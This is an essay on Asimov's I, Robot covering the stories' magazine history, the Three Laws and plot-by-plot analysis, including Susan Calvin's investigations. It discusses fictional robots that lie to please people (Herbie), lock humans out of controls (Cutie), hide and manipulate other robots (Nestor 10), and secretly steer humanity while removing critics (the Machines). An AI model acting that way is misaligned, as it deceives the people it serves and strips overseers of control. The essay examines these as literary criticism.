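# Isaac Asimov's I, Robot (1950) and its robopsychologist, Susan Calvin

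## Asimov's magazine robot stories and the Three Laws, 1940 to 1950

*I, Robot* is a science fiction book by the American writer Isaac Asimov, published by the small Gnome Press in December 1950. It contains nine robot stories, all of which had appeared in magazines over the previous ten years, linked by a reporter's interview with Susan Calvin. Calvin is retiring as "robopsychologist" at United States Robots and Mechanical Men (U.S. Robots), the fictional company that makes the robots, where her job is to predict and explain what robot minds will do. The book is best known for the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules that U.S. Robots builds into its robots so that they will not hurt anyone. The robots usually obey these rules but behave oddly anyway, and the plot is about finding out why.

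### Robots as engineered products

Asimov was twenty and a student at Columbia University in New York when the first of the stories was published in September 1940. In *The Complete Robot*, he recalled that he had wanted to make a few hundred dollars towards his tuition and see his name in print.

As a reader, Asimov also objected to the plot of most robot stories of the 1920s and 1930s, in which someone builds a robot and it destroys its maker. In *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he traced this plot to two works. In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a student of anatomy gives life to a creature that everyone shuns, and it kills the people its maker loves. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, a firm manufactures artificial workers, who rebel and wipe out humanity; the word "robot" comes from this play. Asimov saw an old religious objection behind both works, that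 only God can make a soul, so a human who makes a thinking creature trespasses and deserves what follows. He called the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex", and in some of his early stories the robots are its victims. In "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray" (1942), for instance, a robot built for the Moon gets loose on Earth and wants only to get back to work, but the people it meets run away or shoot at it.

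Asimov argued that a robot is an artefact like any other, and people design artefacts with their dangers in mind. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves. He reasoned that engineers who could build a thinking machine would surely build safeguards into its thinking. In *Gold*, Asimov (2003) granted that these safeguards might be inadequate or might fail under unforeseen stresses, but he thought the makers would learn from each failure how to improve the next model. This concession matters more to the stories than his optimism does, because a robot with perfect safeguards would have given him very little to write about. The critic Gunn (2021) identifies the safeguards as Asimov's contribution to a subject that others had already written about.

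Other writers had already written about likeable robots. "Eando Binder", a joint pen name of the brothers Earl and Otto Binder, published "I, Robot", a story about a saintly robot named Adam Link, in the January 1939 issue of *Amazing Stories*. In a 1979 anthology, Asimov wrote that the story had caught his attention and that two months after reading it he began "Robbie", about a robot nursemaid and the little girl who loves it. Binder's influence is not in doubt, but the two months may be imprecise, since the story was on sale by late 1938 and Asimov elsewhere dated the start of "Robbie" once to 10 May 1939 and once to 10 June. Gnome Press later used Binder's title for Asimov's book, over Asimov's objections. Asimov also named Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy", about a robot who makes a loyal wife, as a story that had impressed him at the time.

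Asimov's recollections also differ on whether the theory or the stories came first. In 1964 he wrote as though he had started with the theory of safeguards and composed stories to fit it. In *The Complete Robot*, however, he admitted that he had set out to write a tearful story of Binder's kind, and that he got a "dim vision" of robots as industrial products, the work of "matter-of-fact engineers", only while writing it. The later version seems more believable, because "Robbie" is a tearful story with one engineering idea in it. The girl's father defends the nursemaid on the ground that it "just can't help being faithful and loving and kind", since its makers built it that way. Inside Science quotes a later remark by Asimov that his robots were sympathetic "because they couldn't help it".

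### Campbell and the wording of the Laws

John W. Campbell, editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, the leading magazine in the field, rejected "Robbie" because it was too much like "Helen O'Loy". *Amazing Stories* also rejected it. Frederik Pohl bought it for *Super Science Stories* and ran it as "Strange Playfellow", a title Asimov hated. Campbell liked the second robot story, "Reason", and from then on he published the series.

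The Three Laws came out of a conversation between Asimov and Campbell on 23 December 1940. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, Asimov held that Campbell had formulated all three, while Campbell felt that they were already implicit in the stories. The novelist Greg Bear describes Campbell presenting the rules to Asimov as a fait accompli. In his late essay in *Gold*, Asimov claimed more of the credit, writing only that Campbell had urged him to make the safeguards explicit. These accounts are largely compatible. Asimov had been writing about robots that followed rules he had never set down, and Campbell identified those rules by reading the stories closely.

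Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics appeared in stages. The *Law of Robotics* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction begins with "Liar!" (*Astounding*, May 1941), in which a character cites one "fundamental law": a robot must never injure a human being, even if another human orders it to. The rule against allowing harm through inaction first appeared with the complete set in "Runaround", in March 1942. Asimov later traced that rule to a satirical couplet by the Victorian poet Arthur Hugh Clough, about the man who will not kill but sees no need to strive "officiously to keep alive". The dictionary's first example of the phrase "Three Laws of Robotics" is from *Astounding* for December 1944, in a comment that the robot bomb, a weapon then in use in the war, violated all three. In "Robbie", the father appeals to the First Law by name in lines that Asimov added for the book in 1950.

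In their settled form the Laws come to this:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm "through inaction".
2. A robot must do as human beings tell it, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must keep itself from destruction, unless doing so would break either of the other two Laws.

As written, the Three Laws are strictly ranked. A human life always outweighs an order, and an order always outweighs the robot's own survival, but the ranking works less simply inside the robot.

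### Potentials in a positronic brain

The Laws are part of the structure of the robot's positronic brain. In *I, Robot*, Asimov describes this brain as a spongy globe of platinum-iridium, about the size of a human brain, which has replaced the "miles of relays and photocells" of older calculating machines. The positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, was a recent discovery when he began the series, and he admitted that his use of the word was "gobbledygook". It matters to the plots that specialists can work out the brain's design mathematically and expect to predict from it how the brain will respond to a given stimulus.

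In "Runaround", Asimov explains how the Laws operate in a robot's brain. Each Law that bears on a situation sets up a "potential", a drive of a certain strength, and the strongest drive prevails. For example, if a robot is walking into danger, the Third Law sets up a potential that turns it back. If somebody has ordered it to go on, the Second Law sets up a higher potential in the other direction, and the robot goes on despite the danger. The Laws are therefore ranked by their usual strengths, which can vary.

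The story takes place on Mercury in 2015. Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan, who test new robots in the field, have come to see whether an abandoned mining station can reopen. The photocell banks that protect the station from the sun are failing, and the men need a kilogram of selenium to repair them. Donovan sends a robot of the new SPD type, "Speedy", to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it has not come back. Donovan has tracked it by radio and found that it went around the pool in a rough circle four times in two hours. When the men get close enough to call to it, Speedy recites Gilbert and Sullivan at them and runs off.

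Powell solves the puzzle by asking Donovan for the exact words of his order. Donovan had casually told Speedy where the selenium was and to get it, so the Second Law potential was weak. Because SPD robots are as expensive as battleships, their designers had also strengthened the Third Law in them. Powell infers that the danger is volcanic gas seeping out near the pool. The gas contains carbon monoxide, which combines with iron to form a volatile compound, iron carbonyl, and a robot is mostly iron.

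Powell's reasoning is easy to write in symbols. Let *A* be the strength of the order, which is the same wherever Speedy stands, and let *D*(*r*) be the strength of the Third Law potential at a distance *r* from the pool, which grows as *r* shrinks. Speedy advances when it is far enough out that *A* exceeds *D*(*r*), and retreats when it is close enough that *D*(*r*) exceeds *A*. At one distance the two are equal, and a step either way drives the robot back to that distance, so it can neither reach the pool nor leave it. The points where the potentials balance form the circle on Donovan's map. This explains how far from the pool Speedy stays, but does not really explain why it keeps running instead of standing still. Powell can only suggest that its strange behaviour comes from the deadlock putting half the paths in its brain "out of kilter", roughly as drink does to a person.

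The men cannot repeat the order more urgently, because Speedy does not respond to orders in this state. Donovan proposes changing *D* instead. The station's laboratory has oxalic acid, which breaks down on heating into water, carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide, and Mercury's sun will supply the heat. Two old robots from an earlier expedition throw jars of the acid, which burst behind Speedy. Speedy backs away from the gas and canters towards the men, and for a moment the plan seems to have worked. Then it slows down, turns and drifts back to its circle. The gas had raised *D* on that side of the pool and pushed the point of balance outwards, but the point moved in again as the gas dispersed. Powell concludes that seven tons of acid would not have been enough, because more gas only moves the point where the two potentials are equal.

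Powell needs a potential that is not part of the balance, and the First Law can provide one. He rides out into the sunlight in a suit that will protect him for about twenty minutes, dismounts, goes too far to get back unaided, and calls to Speedy that he is dying. The old robot he rode out on responds first. Its makers built it never to move without a rider, and Powell orders it to keep away, but it comes after him because a human being is in danger. Speedy hesitates, still reciting, then seizes him and runs for the shade. The First Law potential is far stronger than the other two and draws the robot towards Powell wherever he is, so there is no distance from the pool at which it cancels out. Once Speedy has recovered, Donovan sends it to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and it returns in forty-two minutes.

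Asimov doesn't explain why the First Law had not worked sooner, given that both men would die without the selenium. Speedy probably did not know this, since Donovan's order gave no hint of danger to anyone and a robot can only act on harm it is aware of. The Laws as Powell recites them also differ from the Laws as Speedy's brain applies them. As worded, self-protection gives way to any conflicting order, however casual, so Speedy should have walked into the gas. His brain instead weighs the strength of the order against the strength of the danger. Someone at U.S. Robots had strengthened Speedy's self-protection for sound commercial reasons, without working out what would happen when a weak order met a strong danger.

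This became the pattern for the series. Every potential in the robot's brain acts as the designers intended, but the resulting behaviour surprises the people who depend on it, and they have to work out its cause. Asimov restated the pattern at the start of "Reason", where Powell and Donovan face another new brain that does not work the way the "slide-rule geniuses" say it should. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes Asimov's remark that the Laws' 61 words held "just enough ambiguity" for new conflicts. That is one explanation of why the Laws kept yielding plots, and it is true of stories that depend on what counts as harm or as a human being. It does not cover "Runaround", where the wording of the Laws is clear and the trouble comes from the relative strengths of the potentials.

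### The order of publication

The nine stories came out in this order, which is not the order of the book:

| Story | Magazine | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Robbie" (as "Strange Playfellow") | *Super Science Stories* | September 1940 |
| "Reason" | *Astounding* | April 1941 |
| "Liar!" | *Astounding* | May 1941 |
| "Runaround" | *Astounding* | March 1942 |
| "Catch That Rabbit" | *Astounding* | February 1944 |
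| "Escape!" (as "Paradoxical Escape") | *Astounding* | August 1945 |
| "Evidence" | *Astounding* | September 1946 |
| "Little Lost Robot" | *Astounding* | March 1947 |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | *Astounding* | June 1950 |

"Liar!", about a robot that can read minds, introduced Susan Calvin. It also contains the first recorded use of the word "robotics". Asimov always credited "Runaround" with the first use, and could recite the magazine page, the column and the word's position in it. But the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *robotics* entry cites a line from "Liar!", published ten months earlier, about three of the world's greatest "experts in robotics" falling into an elementary trap. When he used the word, Asimov assumed that it already existed.

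The stories came more slowly after 1942. Asimov wrote "Evidence", about a politician who may be a robot, during about nine months in the Army, partly in a library where the librarian let him stay locked in over lunch. "The Evitable Conflict" appeared six months before *I, Robot*. It deals with computers rather than robots, though he thought the distinction hardly mattered.

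## How the 1950 book joins nine stories into one history

### Gnome Press and "Mind and Iron"

According to a history of the robot stories that forum member j d worthington quotes, Asimov met Martin Greenberg, who ran Gnome Press, on 28 December 1949 and signed a contract with him two days later. Greenberg wanted a collection of the robot stories, and Asimov began assembling it in March 1950. He took the eight stories from *Astounding* and added "Robbie". He left out "Victory Unintentional" and "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray", which he thought weaker, and two stories that no magazine had yet published. With the new linking passages, the book came to 70,000 words, which he felt was enough.

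Asimov called the collection *Mind and Iron*. Accounts differ on how it became *I, Robot*. Frederik Pohl, by then Asimov's agent, remembered that he offered Binder's title as a stopgap when Greenberg needed one for the contract, and that nobody got round to changing it. In Asimov's account, Greenberg proposed the title himself and dismissed Asimov's objections. Both could be right if Pohl never told Asimov about the stopgap.

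The old title, *Mind and Iron*, survives in the opening interview, where Calvin tells the reporter what she supposes a robot is to him: "Gears and metal; electricity and positrons. Mind and iron!" She adds that humans make robots and can destroy them if necessary. Then she tells him that he is wrong, and that robots are "a cleaner, better breed than we are". The old title would therefore have named the book after a view that its main character rejects. *I, Robot* fits no better, since it suggests a robot narrator and the book has none, but Asimov came to think that it helped sales.

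Gnome Press printed 5,000 copies at $2.50 each. Asimov gave the publication date as 2 December 1950, but the copyright registration is dated 20 December and newspapers seem not to have mentioned the book until January, so his date may be a few weeks early. He complained that Greenberg never paid him any royalties.

### The interview

The frame story takes place in 2057. An unnamed thirty-two-year-old reporter is writing feature articles about Calvin, now seventy-five, for a news agency that serves the Solar System. He has spent three days at U.S. Robots and has learned only about her promotions, patents and published papers. He wants human-interest material, and she tells him stories about robots. When she learns his age, she remarks that he cannot remember a world without robots.

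Between the stories, Calvin tells the history that connects them. Labour unions opposed robots as competition for jobs, and some religious groups called the robots' makers blasphemers. In 2002 U.S. Robots produced a robot that could both walk and talk, which hardened the opposition, and between 2003 and 2007 most governments banned robots from Earth except for scientific research. The company nearly failed but survived by selling robots for use on other worlds. This invented history explains why the next three stories are set on Mercury, on a space station and on an asteroid. In later linking passages, Calvin describes how nations merged into large Regions after a last world war and the Regions formed a federation in 2044.

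The nine stories are the reporter's work, based on two old people's memories and a good deal of invention, though summaries of the book often state that Calvin tells them all. Calvin says of the robot nursemaid, "I never knew him", and she heard about the case only later. She knows "a little" about the adventures of Powell and Donovan, so the reporter asks her for an outline and gets the rest from Powell, now a grandfather in New York. When the reporter next sees Calvin, he admits to the reader that he has "dramatized the bare bones of her recital" and added the conversation, and he asks her to check his articles for libel. His invention accounts for scenes at which neither Calvin nor Powell was present, such as the quarrels between the nursemaid's owners nearly sixty years earlier. Asimov probably chose this method as a quick way to attach third-person magazine stories to an interview, rather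 than as a subtle game with narrators, and it works well enough.

After the last story, Calvin stands up and tells the reporter that her life is over and that he will see what comes next. He adds that he never saw her again and that she died the previous month, at eighty-two. He must therefore be writing in about 2064, seven years after the interview.

### Revisions and slips

Asimov also changed the stories themselves. In the museum scene of "Robbie", a girl in her mid-teens sits taking notes near an exhibit called the Talking Robot. A sentence in brackets explains that she is Susan Calvin and that her school physics paper was the first of her many on robotics. She cannot have been in the magazine version, which came out before "Liar!" introduced her. Her age fits the book's dates, since she was born in 1982 and the scene takes place in 1998.

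The Powell and Donovan stories are joined in a similar way. "Runaround" ends with the two men looking forward to the cold of a space station after the heat of Mercury, and "Reason" opens half a year later, when they have changed their minds. But "Reason" was published eleven months before "Runaround", so its opening must have been added for the book. At the end of "Reason", a colleague mentions a new "multiple robot" for asteroid mining, which is the subject of "Catch That Rabbit", published almost three years later. In the book, Powell also uses the First and Second Laws to explain what happened in "Reason". The complete set of Laws did not appear in print until 1942, after "Reason" was first published, so this explanation is almost certainly an addition too, and it affects the story's meaning.

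Other details do not fit. In "Runaround" Powell says "old lady Calvin" told him about his next posting, but the book sets the story in 2015, when she is about thirty-three. "Runaround" appeared after "Liar!", so the phrase may already have been in the magazine version, before Asimov gave Calvin a birth year. It may also be just an employee's name for a superior. In the introduction Calvin takes her doctorate and joins U.S. Robots in 2008, but a few pages later she says she joined in 2007. The 2007 date fits the fiftieth anniversary the reporter is writing about. The old robots in "Runaround" have been on Mercury for ten years in one paragraph and are fifty years old in another. The reporter thinks the interstellar engine is about twenty years old, but "Escape!", in which a machine designs it, directly follows events of 2029.

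In the book's order, the stories run like this:

| Story | Magazine date | Date in the book | The robot's job | Calvin's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Robbie" | September 1940 | 1998 | Nursemaid | A teenager in one scene |
| "Runaround" | March 1942 | 2015 | Fetching selenium on Mercury | A mention |
| "Reason" | April 1941 | Half a year later | Running an energy station | None |
| "Catch That Rabbit" | February 1944 | At least six months after "Reason" | Mining an asteroid with six helpers | None |
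| "Liar!" | May 1941 | 2021 | None yet; it reads minds by accident | Studies the robot and is deceived by it |
| "Little Lost Robot" | March 1947 | 2029 | Assisting physicists | Leads the search for it |
| "Escape!" | August 1945 | Just after "Little Lost Robot" | Designing a starship | Handles the machine |
| "Evidence" | September 1946 | 2032 | Lawyer and candidate for mayor, if he is a robot | Expert witness to the dispute |
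| "The Evitable Conflict" | June 1950 | 2052 | Managing the world economy | Explains what the Machines are doing |

Asimov grouped the three Powell and Donovan stories, then the stories in which Calvin is the main investigator, and finally the two about the politician Stephen Byerley. In the new order, the machines' responsibilities also grow, from one child to the whole human race.

### A child, a power station and a mine

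Robbie cannot speak, and its only purpose is to look after eight-year-old Gloria Weston. Her father paid half a year's income for it. Her mother has come to dislike it, partly because it has no soul and partly because of the neighbours, and after a week of arguments her husband gives in. They send Robbie away while Gloria is at a show and give her a collie, which she refuses to have in the house. When they take her to New York to help her forget Robbie, she assumes they are going to hire detectives to find it. At the museum she asks the Talking Robot whether it has seen "a robot just like you". The machine has never had to think of itself as a member of a group, and the attempt burns out half a dozen of its coils.

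Her father then arranges a tour of the U.S. Robots factory, supposedly to convince her that robots are only metal and wire. Gloria sees Robbie at a workbench and runs towards him, into the path of a tractor. The human overseers cannot stop the tractor in time, and Robbie snatches her away. Mrs Weston works out that her husband had Robbie put there. He admits it, though he had not foreseen the tractor, and she agrees that the robot can stay "until he rusts".

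This ending supports Mr Weston's claim that a robot is safer than a human nurse. It is also rather convenient, because the danger comes from a human plan and a machine with no brain, while the robot does everything right. In the frame, Calvin immediately undoes the happy ending. Robbie had done nothing wrong, but she says it did not stay until it rusted, because the ban came and Gloria had to give it up, probably at fifteen.

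In "Reason" far more people depend on the robot, and it does not believe that they exist. Solar Station #5 collects the sun's energy and beams it to the planets. Powell and Donovan have assembled QT-1, "Cutie", to run the station without human help, but Cutie does not believe that they made it. Like Descartes, it starts from the certainty that it thinks and therefore exists. It then reasons that no being can create another superior to itself, and that humans cannot have made a robot because they are soft, burn food inefficiently and lose consciousness every night. It concludes that its creator must be the Energy Converter, which everyone on the station serves and which it calls the Master. The other robots accept Cutie as the Master's prophet, and they shut the two men out of the control room.

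The men try to persuade Cutie with evidence. They spend three hours assembling a simple robot while Cutie watches, but it replies that they have only joined parts the Master created. They point to the books in the station's library, all of which Cutie has read. It says the Master wrote them to give beings of limited intelligence an explanation they could manage. Powell sees that no fact will help, because Cutie reasons soundly from different assumptions. "You can prove anything you want by coldly logical reason", he says, if you choose the right postulates.

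Meanwhile a storm of electrons is heading for the beam to Earth. A deviation of a hundredth of a millisecond of arc would burn hundreds of square miles. After the storm, Cutie brings the men its readings, which show that it held the beam to within a ten-thousandth of a millisecond. Cutie doesn't understand why they are so pleased, because it kept the dials level only to follow the Master's wishes. Powell decides that Cutie was obeying the First Law all along. It could control the beam better than the men could, so the First Law required it to keep them away from the controls, despite their orders. He asks Donovan what difference it makes what the robot believes, and even thinks of sending new QT robots to the station to learn the religion before they start work elsewhere.

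Powell's explanation that Cutie protects people "whether he knows it or not" doesn't fit "Runaround", where the First Law moves Speedy only when Powell makes his danger plain. Cutie thinks Earth is an illusion, so it has no reason to suppose that anyone is in the way of the beam. The simpler explanation is that the dials were designed so that keeping them level keeps the beam in place, and Cutie keeps them level for its own reasons. In that case, the men have found out that the robot is reliable as long as the Master's wishes and Earth's safety require the same thing, and they have seen it handle only one storm. Powell is very tired and wants to go home, which may be why he doesn't pursue the question.

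In "Catch That Rabbit", a robot called DV-5, or "Dave", directs six smaller robots through "positronic fields", which no one at U.S. Robots understands. The company has sold the team as able to mine without supervision. The robots dig perfectly when a human is nearby, but when left alone they sometimes bring back no ore, and Dave cannot remember why. Powell tests Dave for two hours and finds nothing wrong with its brain. He and Donovan then set up a viewing screen and see the seven robots marching up and down a tunnel in formation. Donovan suspects that Dave is training an army. Powell points out that a robot with such ambitions would have to be free of the First Law, and that the factory would have caught the fault.

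One of the helpers remembers that each episode began in an emergency, when the robots received an order and then, before they could act on it, a second order to march. The men watch the screen in shifts for eight days without learning what the first order was. They finally bring down part of the tunnel roof to create an emergency, but trap themselves behind the rubble with about six hours of air. Dave and its helpers dance towards them and then away. Powell shoots one of the helpers, and Dave immediately recovers and comes to dig the men out.

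Powell has realised that the content of the order does not matter. Normally some of the six helpers are doing routine work that needs little attention. In an emergency with no human present to share the burden, Dave has to direct all six at once, which overloads some circuit that can handle five. Powell guesses that the marching was Dave twiddling its fingers. The test of the brain at rest missed the fault because it appears only under the conditions for which the customer is buying the robot. The men can still find it by changing one thing and watching what happens.

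### The Machines' small mistakes

By 2052, in "The Evitable Conflict", four positronic computers called the Machines guide the economy, one for each Region of the world. They take in economic data and tell managers and officials what to produce and where. War, famine and unemployment have ended. Byerley, whose opponents in "Evidence" accused him of being a robot, is World Co-ordinator, the head of the world government. He asks Calvin to visit because a few things have gone slightly wrong. A steel company has produced 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, the mercury mines at Almadén in Spain are producing too little, and a food plant at Tientsin in China is laying off workers.

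None of this does much damage, but Byerley is worried because the Machines are subject to the First Law and should not allow even small harms. No one can check their calculations, because engineers reached the Machines in ten steps, each time using the latest positronic brain to design a more complicated one. The Machines' only answer is that "the matter admits of no explanation".

Byerley has travelled to all four Regions and found that people connected with the errors belong to the Society for Humanity, a small movement of able and powerful people who object to taking directions from a computer. He concludes that they have been disobeying the Machines to discredit them, and he wants to outlaw the Society.

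Calvin tells him that he has cause and effect the wrong way round. Her argument has several steps:

1. Disobedience cannot explain the errors. When a manager ignores an instruction, the result goes into the data for the next problem. The Machine learns how far he strays and in which direction, and it adjusts its next instruction so that his disobedience produces the right outcome.
2. If the errors remain, the Machines must intend them.
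3. The errors hurt particular people. The manager at Tientsin and the engineer on the canal have lost their positions, the company at Almadén has lost control of the mines, and the directors of the steel company are losing their grip on the industry. Nobody has lost the means to live.
4. The Machines work for all of humanity, so for them the First Law forbids harm to humanity where it used to forbid harm to a human being.
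5. Economic collapse would harm humanity more than anything else, and the loss of the Machines would bring it about. They must therefore protect themselves, and they are removing the people who might destroy them, as gently as they can.
6. They will not admit any of this, because it would hurt people to learn that they no longer direct their own affairs.

The fourth and fifth steps change the Laws a great deal. Under the original First Law, a robot could not make an engineer lose his job for the general good. Self-preservation, once the weakest of the Laws, now has the force of the First because everyone else's safety depends on the Machines' survival. Calvin's argument fits everything that Byerley found, but its weakness is that she does not test it, whereas Powell tested his idea about Dave by shooting one of the robot's helpers. Her argument also implies that the Machines will refuse to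 confirm it.

Byerley says that if Calvin is right, so is the Society, and mankind has lost its say in its own future. She answers that mankind never had a say, because its future had always depended on climate, war and economic forces that nobody understood. Byerley calls this horrible, but she suggests it may be wonderful, because from now on all conflicts are "evitable", or avoidable.

### Two readings of the ending

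Calvin's reading is the hopeful one, and Asimov prepares for it early in the story. Byerley describes struggles that people once thought inevitable, between royal houses, between Catholics and Protestants, and between capitalism and communism. Each faded without a final victory when circumstances changed. For readers in June 1950, less than a year after the first Soviet atomic bomb, the idea that the last of these might stop mattering had an obvious appeal. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, in *Fantastyka i futurologia*, praised the story's central theme as valuable for thinking about the future. He was judging the idea as a forecast, and someone could agree with him and still not want to live under the Machines.

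The darker reading begins with Byerley's objection, and Asimov's later fiction strengthened it. In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robot R. Daneel Olivaw formulates the "Zeroth Law", which places the good of humanity above the safety of any individual. Bear, who later wrote about Daneel, describes the result as "a sort of one-robot Illuminati", a hidden manipulator of human history, and thinks Asimov was well aware of the law's "dire implications". Bear is describing the later novels, but the Machines in the 1950 book already reason this way, also in secret.

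Asimov ends the book with Calvin speaking of robots standing between mankind and destruction, which suggests that he mostly agreed with her. But he did not make her case as strong as he could have. She admits that no one knows what is ultimately good for humanity. She says it might be a farming society with fewer people, or one with rigid castes, and that the Machines would lead people there without telling them, because they would resist. She has also called robots a better breed than humans, while Byerley, who argues for human control, is probably a robot himself.

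The hopeful reading depends on the Machines being right about all this, and the earlier stories give some reason for doubt. When Speedy and Dave went wrong, Powell and Donovan could work out the cause and then act on it. Calvin can only infer why the Machines behave as they do, without being sure she is right, and she cannot do anything about it.

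## Susan Calvin and how she reads machine minds, 1941 to 1986

Before the Machines, Calvin worked on robots she could question, test and, if necessary, destroy. Her training was mostly mathematical. At Columbia she studied cybernetics, learning to design positronic brains on paper and predict their responses. U.S. Robots then hired her as its first robopsychologist.

In the stories, people call Calvin in when a robot's brain has done something that its design doesn't explain, and she hardly ever predicts anything from a design. In "Liar!" the director of research, Alfred Lanning, has a colleague check the assembly line and tells Calvin to study the robot itself and "work backward", which fairly describes her job from then on. In "Escape!" she explains why this is possible. Robot psychology is "far from perfect", she says, but she can at least discuss the brains' behaviour in qualitative terms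 because humans build them according to human values.

Asimov introduces Calvin as a "frosty girl, plain and colorless" who dislikes the world and hides from it behind her intellect. She prefers robots. At about fifty she tells a politician that robots differ from men in being "essentially decent". Decades later, as an old woman, she tells the reporter that robots are a cleaner, better breed.

Some accounts say that Asimov modelled Calvin on Mary Caldwell, who taught chemistry at Columbia while he was studying it there. The similar surnames and shared university are only circumstantial evidence, and Asimov named no model when he introduced the later Calvin stories in 1964. He may well have borrowed Caldwell's name, but there seems to be no good evidence that he borrowed her personality. Shmoop's *Susan Calvin*, an unsigned study guide, mentions another theory, that the name alludes to Calvinism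 and its low opinion of human nature.

### A robot that spares people's feelings

In 2021 a robot called RB-34, or "Herbie", comes off the assembly line able to read minds. Making a positronic brain takes 75,234 operations, and nobody knows which one went wrong. Calvin brings Herbie physics textbooks, which bore it, and novels, which it likes because it finds human feelings much harder to understand than science. It knows that she is in love with Milton Ashe, a younger colleague, and tells her that he loves her too. It says the pretty visitor she once saw with him was only his cousin. It also tells Peter Bogert, the company's mathematician, that Lanning has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him.

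Calvin starts wearing make-up. Then Ashe shows her a sketch of the house he wants to buy and says that he is marrying the visitor. When Calvin confronts Herbie, it tells her that she is dreaming, a lie so desperate that she realizes what it has been doing. The First Law forbids injuring people, which includes hurting their feelings, and Herbie can foresee which answers would hurt, so it tells people what they want to hear. Calvin had missed an obvious clue earlier. When Herbie told her that the visitor was Ashe's cousin, she remarked that this was exactly what she used to pretend to herself.

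The first test of her idea happens by accident. Lanning and Bogert ask Herbie whether Lanning has resigned. It cannot answer, because with both men in the room any answer would hurt one of them. Calvin then asks what went wrong in its assembly. Herbie knows, but telling them would hurt the two men, who would lose face if a machine solved the problem for them. Withholding the solution would also hurt them, because they want it. Calvin keeps repeating both halves of the dilemma as she walks towards the robot, until it screams and collapses permanently.

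Powell could break Speedy's deadlock by bringing in the First Law, but Herbie's deadlock is within the First Law, and no higher Law exists to break it. Herbie's deadlock depends on the rule against allowing harm through inaction, since otherwise he could keep quiet. Bogert recites that rule in the book, but the magazine version of "Liar!" came out before the rule had appeared in print. Asimov later admitted making significant changes to the story, and Bogert's recital was probably one of them.

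Calvin's explanation is right, but she uses it vindictively. She tells her colleagues that nothing is wrong with Herbie, "only with us", and a few minutes later drives the robot insane and says it deserved it. The company never makes another mind-reading robot and never finds out how it made this one.

Asimov Reviews, a story criticism website, asks whether an ordinary robot would have lied in the same way if Calvin had told it aloud about her unhappiness. Under her theory, it would have, so any robot in the series might lie to anyone who confides in it. Asimov doesn't answer the question in this story.

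### One robot among sixty-three

In "Little Lost Robot", set in 2029, the government is developing an interstellar engine at Hyper Base, among the asteroids. The men there sometimes work briefly in weak gamma radiation, which does them no harm. Ordinary robots kept rushing in to rescue them, and stronger fields destroyed the robots' brains. The government therefore had U.S. Robots make a few NS-2 robots, or "Nestors", with a First Law that forbids them to harm a human being but doesn't require them to prevent harm. The company kept this from Calvin. Gerald Black, a young physicist, has now sworn at one of these modified robots, Nestor 10, and told it to go lose itself. It has hidden among the sixty-two ordinary Nestors on a cargo ship, which now has sixty-three on board.

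Calvin makes Black repeat what he said word for word, including the swearing. Bogert thinks the robot is just obeying an order, and rather admires how it has done so. Calvin thinks it is also offended. She believes robots resent taking orders from people because they are stronger and in some ways cleverer, and that only the First Law keeps this resentment down. Half of the Law may not be enough. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight over someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, so letting go would do no harm. It could then decide not to catch the weight, and its version of the Law would allow that too.

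She first spends five hours interviewing all sixty-three robots but learns nothing. Bogert finds nothing odd in the wording or timing of their answers. He suggests a finer analysis, but Calvin wants a difference that anyone could see, because a mistake would let the robot escape.

They next test for the missing half of the First Law. A man sits in a chair while a weight falls towards him, and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment. Ordinary robots have to jump up to save him, even once they know that he is safe. Nestor 10 is free to stay where it is, but it jumps up with the rest all ten times. Bogert had hoped that it would react late the first time, but a robot's voluntary movements are as fast as its reflexes.

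Calvin then tries to take away Nestor 10's choice. She tells the robots that they will have to cross electric cables that will kill them, though a relay would cut the current. The First Law should make the ordinary robots attempt the rescue anyway. Nestor 10 has no duty to rescue anyone and no order to move, so the Third Law should keep it in its seat. This time none of the sixty-three moves. When Calvin questions them, they all say that a robot that died on the way could not save the man, or anyone else later. One of them had suggested this the night before, but the robot she asks cannot remember which. It was Nestor 10, which could not join the rescue and so had persuaded the others to stay seated.

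The solution relies on the physics that the men at Hyper Base have taught their Nestors. Ordinary Nestors can detect radiation but cannot tell one kind from another. Bogert warns each robot separately that gamma rays will lie between it and the person in danger, and that it may as well stay in its seat. The robots get no chance to talk to one another afterwards. Calvin plays the person in danger herself, and Black floods the space with harmless infrared instead of gamma rays. Sixty-two robots stay seated, but Nestor 10 recognises the infrared, expects the others to run to her rescue, and takes two steps before it remembers that they can't tell the difference.

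The lost robot had escaped twice by matching its behaviour to the other robots'. To do so again it had to remember how little they knew, and Calvin thinks its sense of superiority made it forget. She admits she wasn't sure the trick would work, and it nearly gets her killed. The robot comes towards her, talking partly about its order to stay lost and partly about its intelligence and the weakness of its masters. It knocks her down before Black stops it with real gamma rays. Judging by what it says, she and Bogert were both partly right about its motives. Her proposed remedy looks worse, since she had repeatedly demanded the destruction of all sixty-three robots and sixty-two of them were sound.

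### Telling a computer not to mind about death

In "Escape!" Calvin has to make a danger seem smaller than it is. A rival firm, Consolidated, has wrecked its own thinking machine, apparently by asking it to design an interstellar engine. Consolidated now offers U.S. Robots 200,000 dollars to design the engine from the same data, or half that to prove that no solution exists. Managers at U.S. Robots suspect that Consolidated wants to wreck their computer, the Brain, as well.

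Calvin thinks the problem involves people dying, so a machine bound by the First Law can neither solve it nor refuse an urgent demand for an answer. Consolidated's machine was only a calculator and broke at once. She expects The Brain to be more resilient because it has the personality of a child. If they feed it the data a little at a time, she thinks it will hesitate at the dangerous sheet and hand it back. She tells it not to get excited when it reaches that sheet, because "we don't mind", even about death.

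The Brain hands nothing back, says it can build the ship, and finishes it two months later. When Powell and Donovan go aboard to look round, the ship takes off with them. They find no controls, a radio that can only receive, and no food except beans and milk. During the jump out of the galaxy they both seem to die, and Powell hears an advertisement for coffins.

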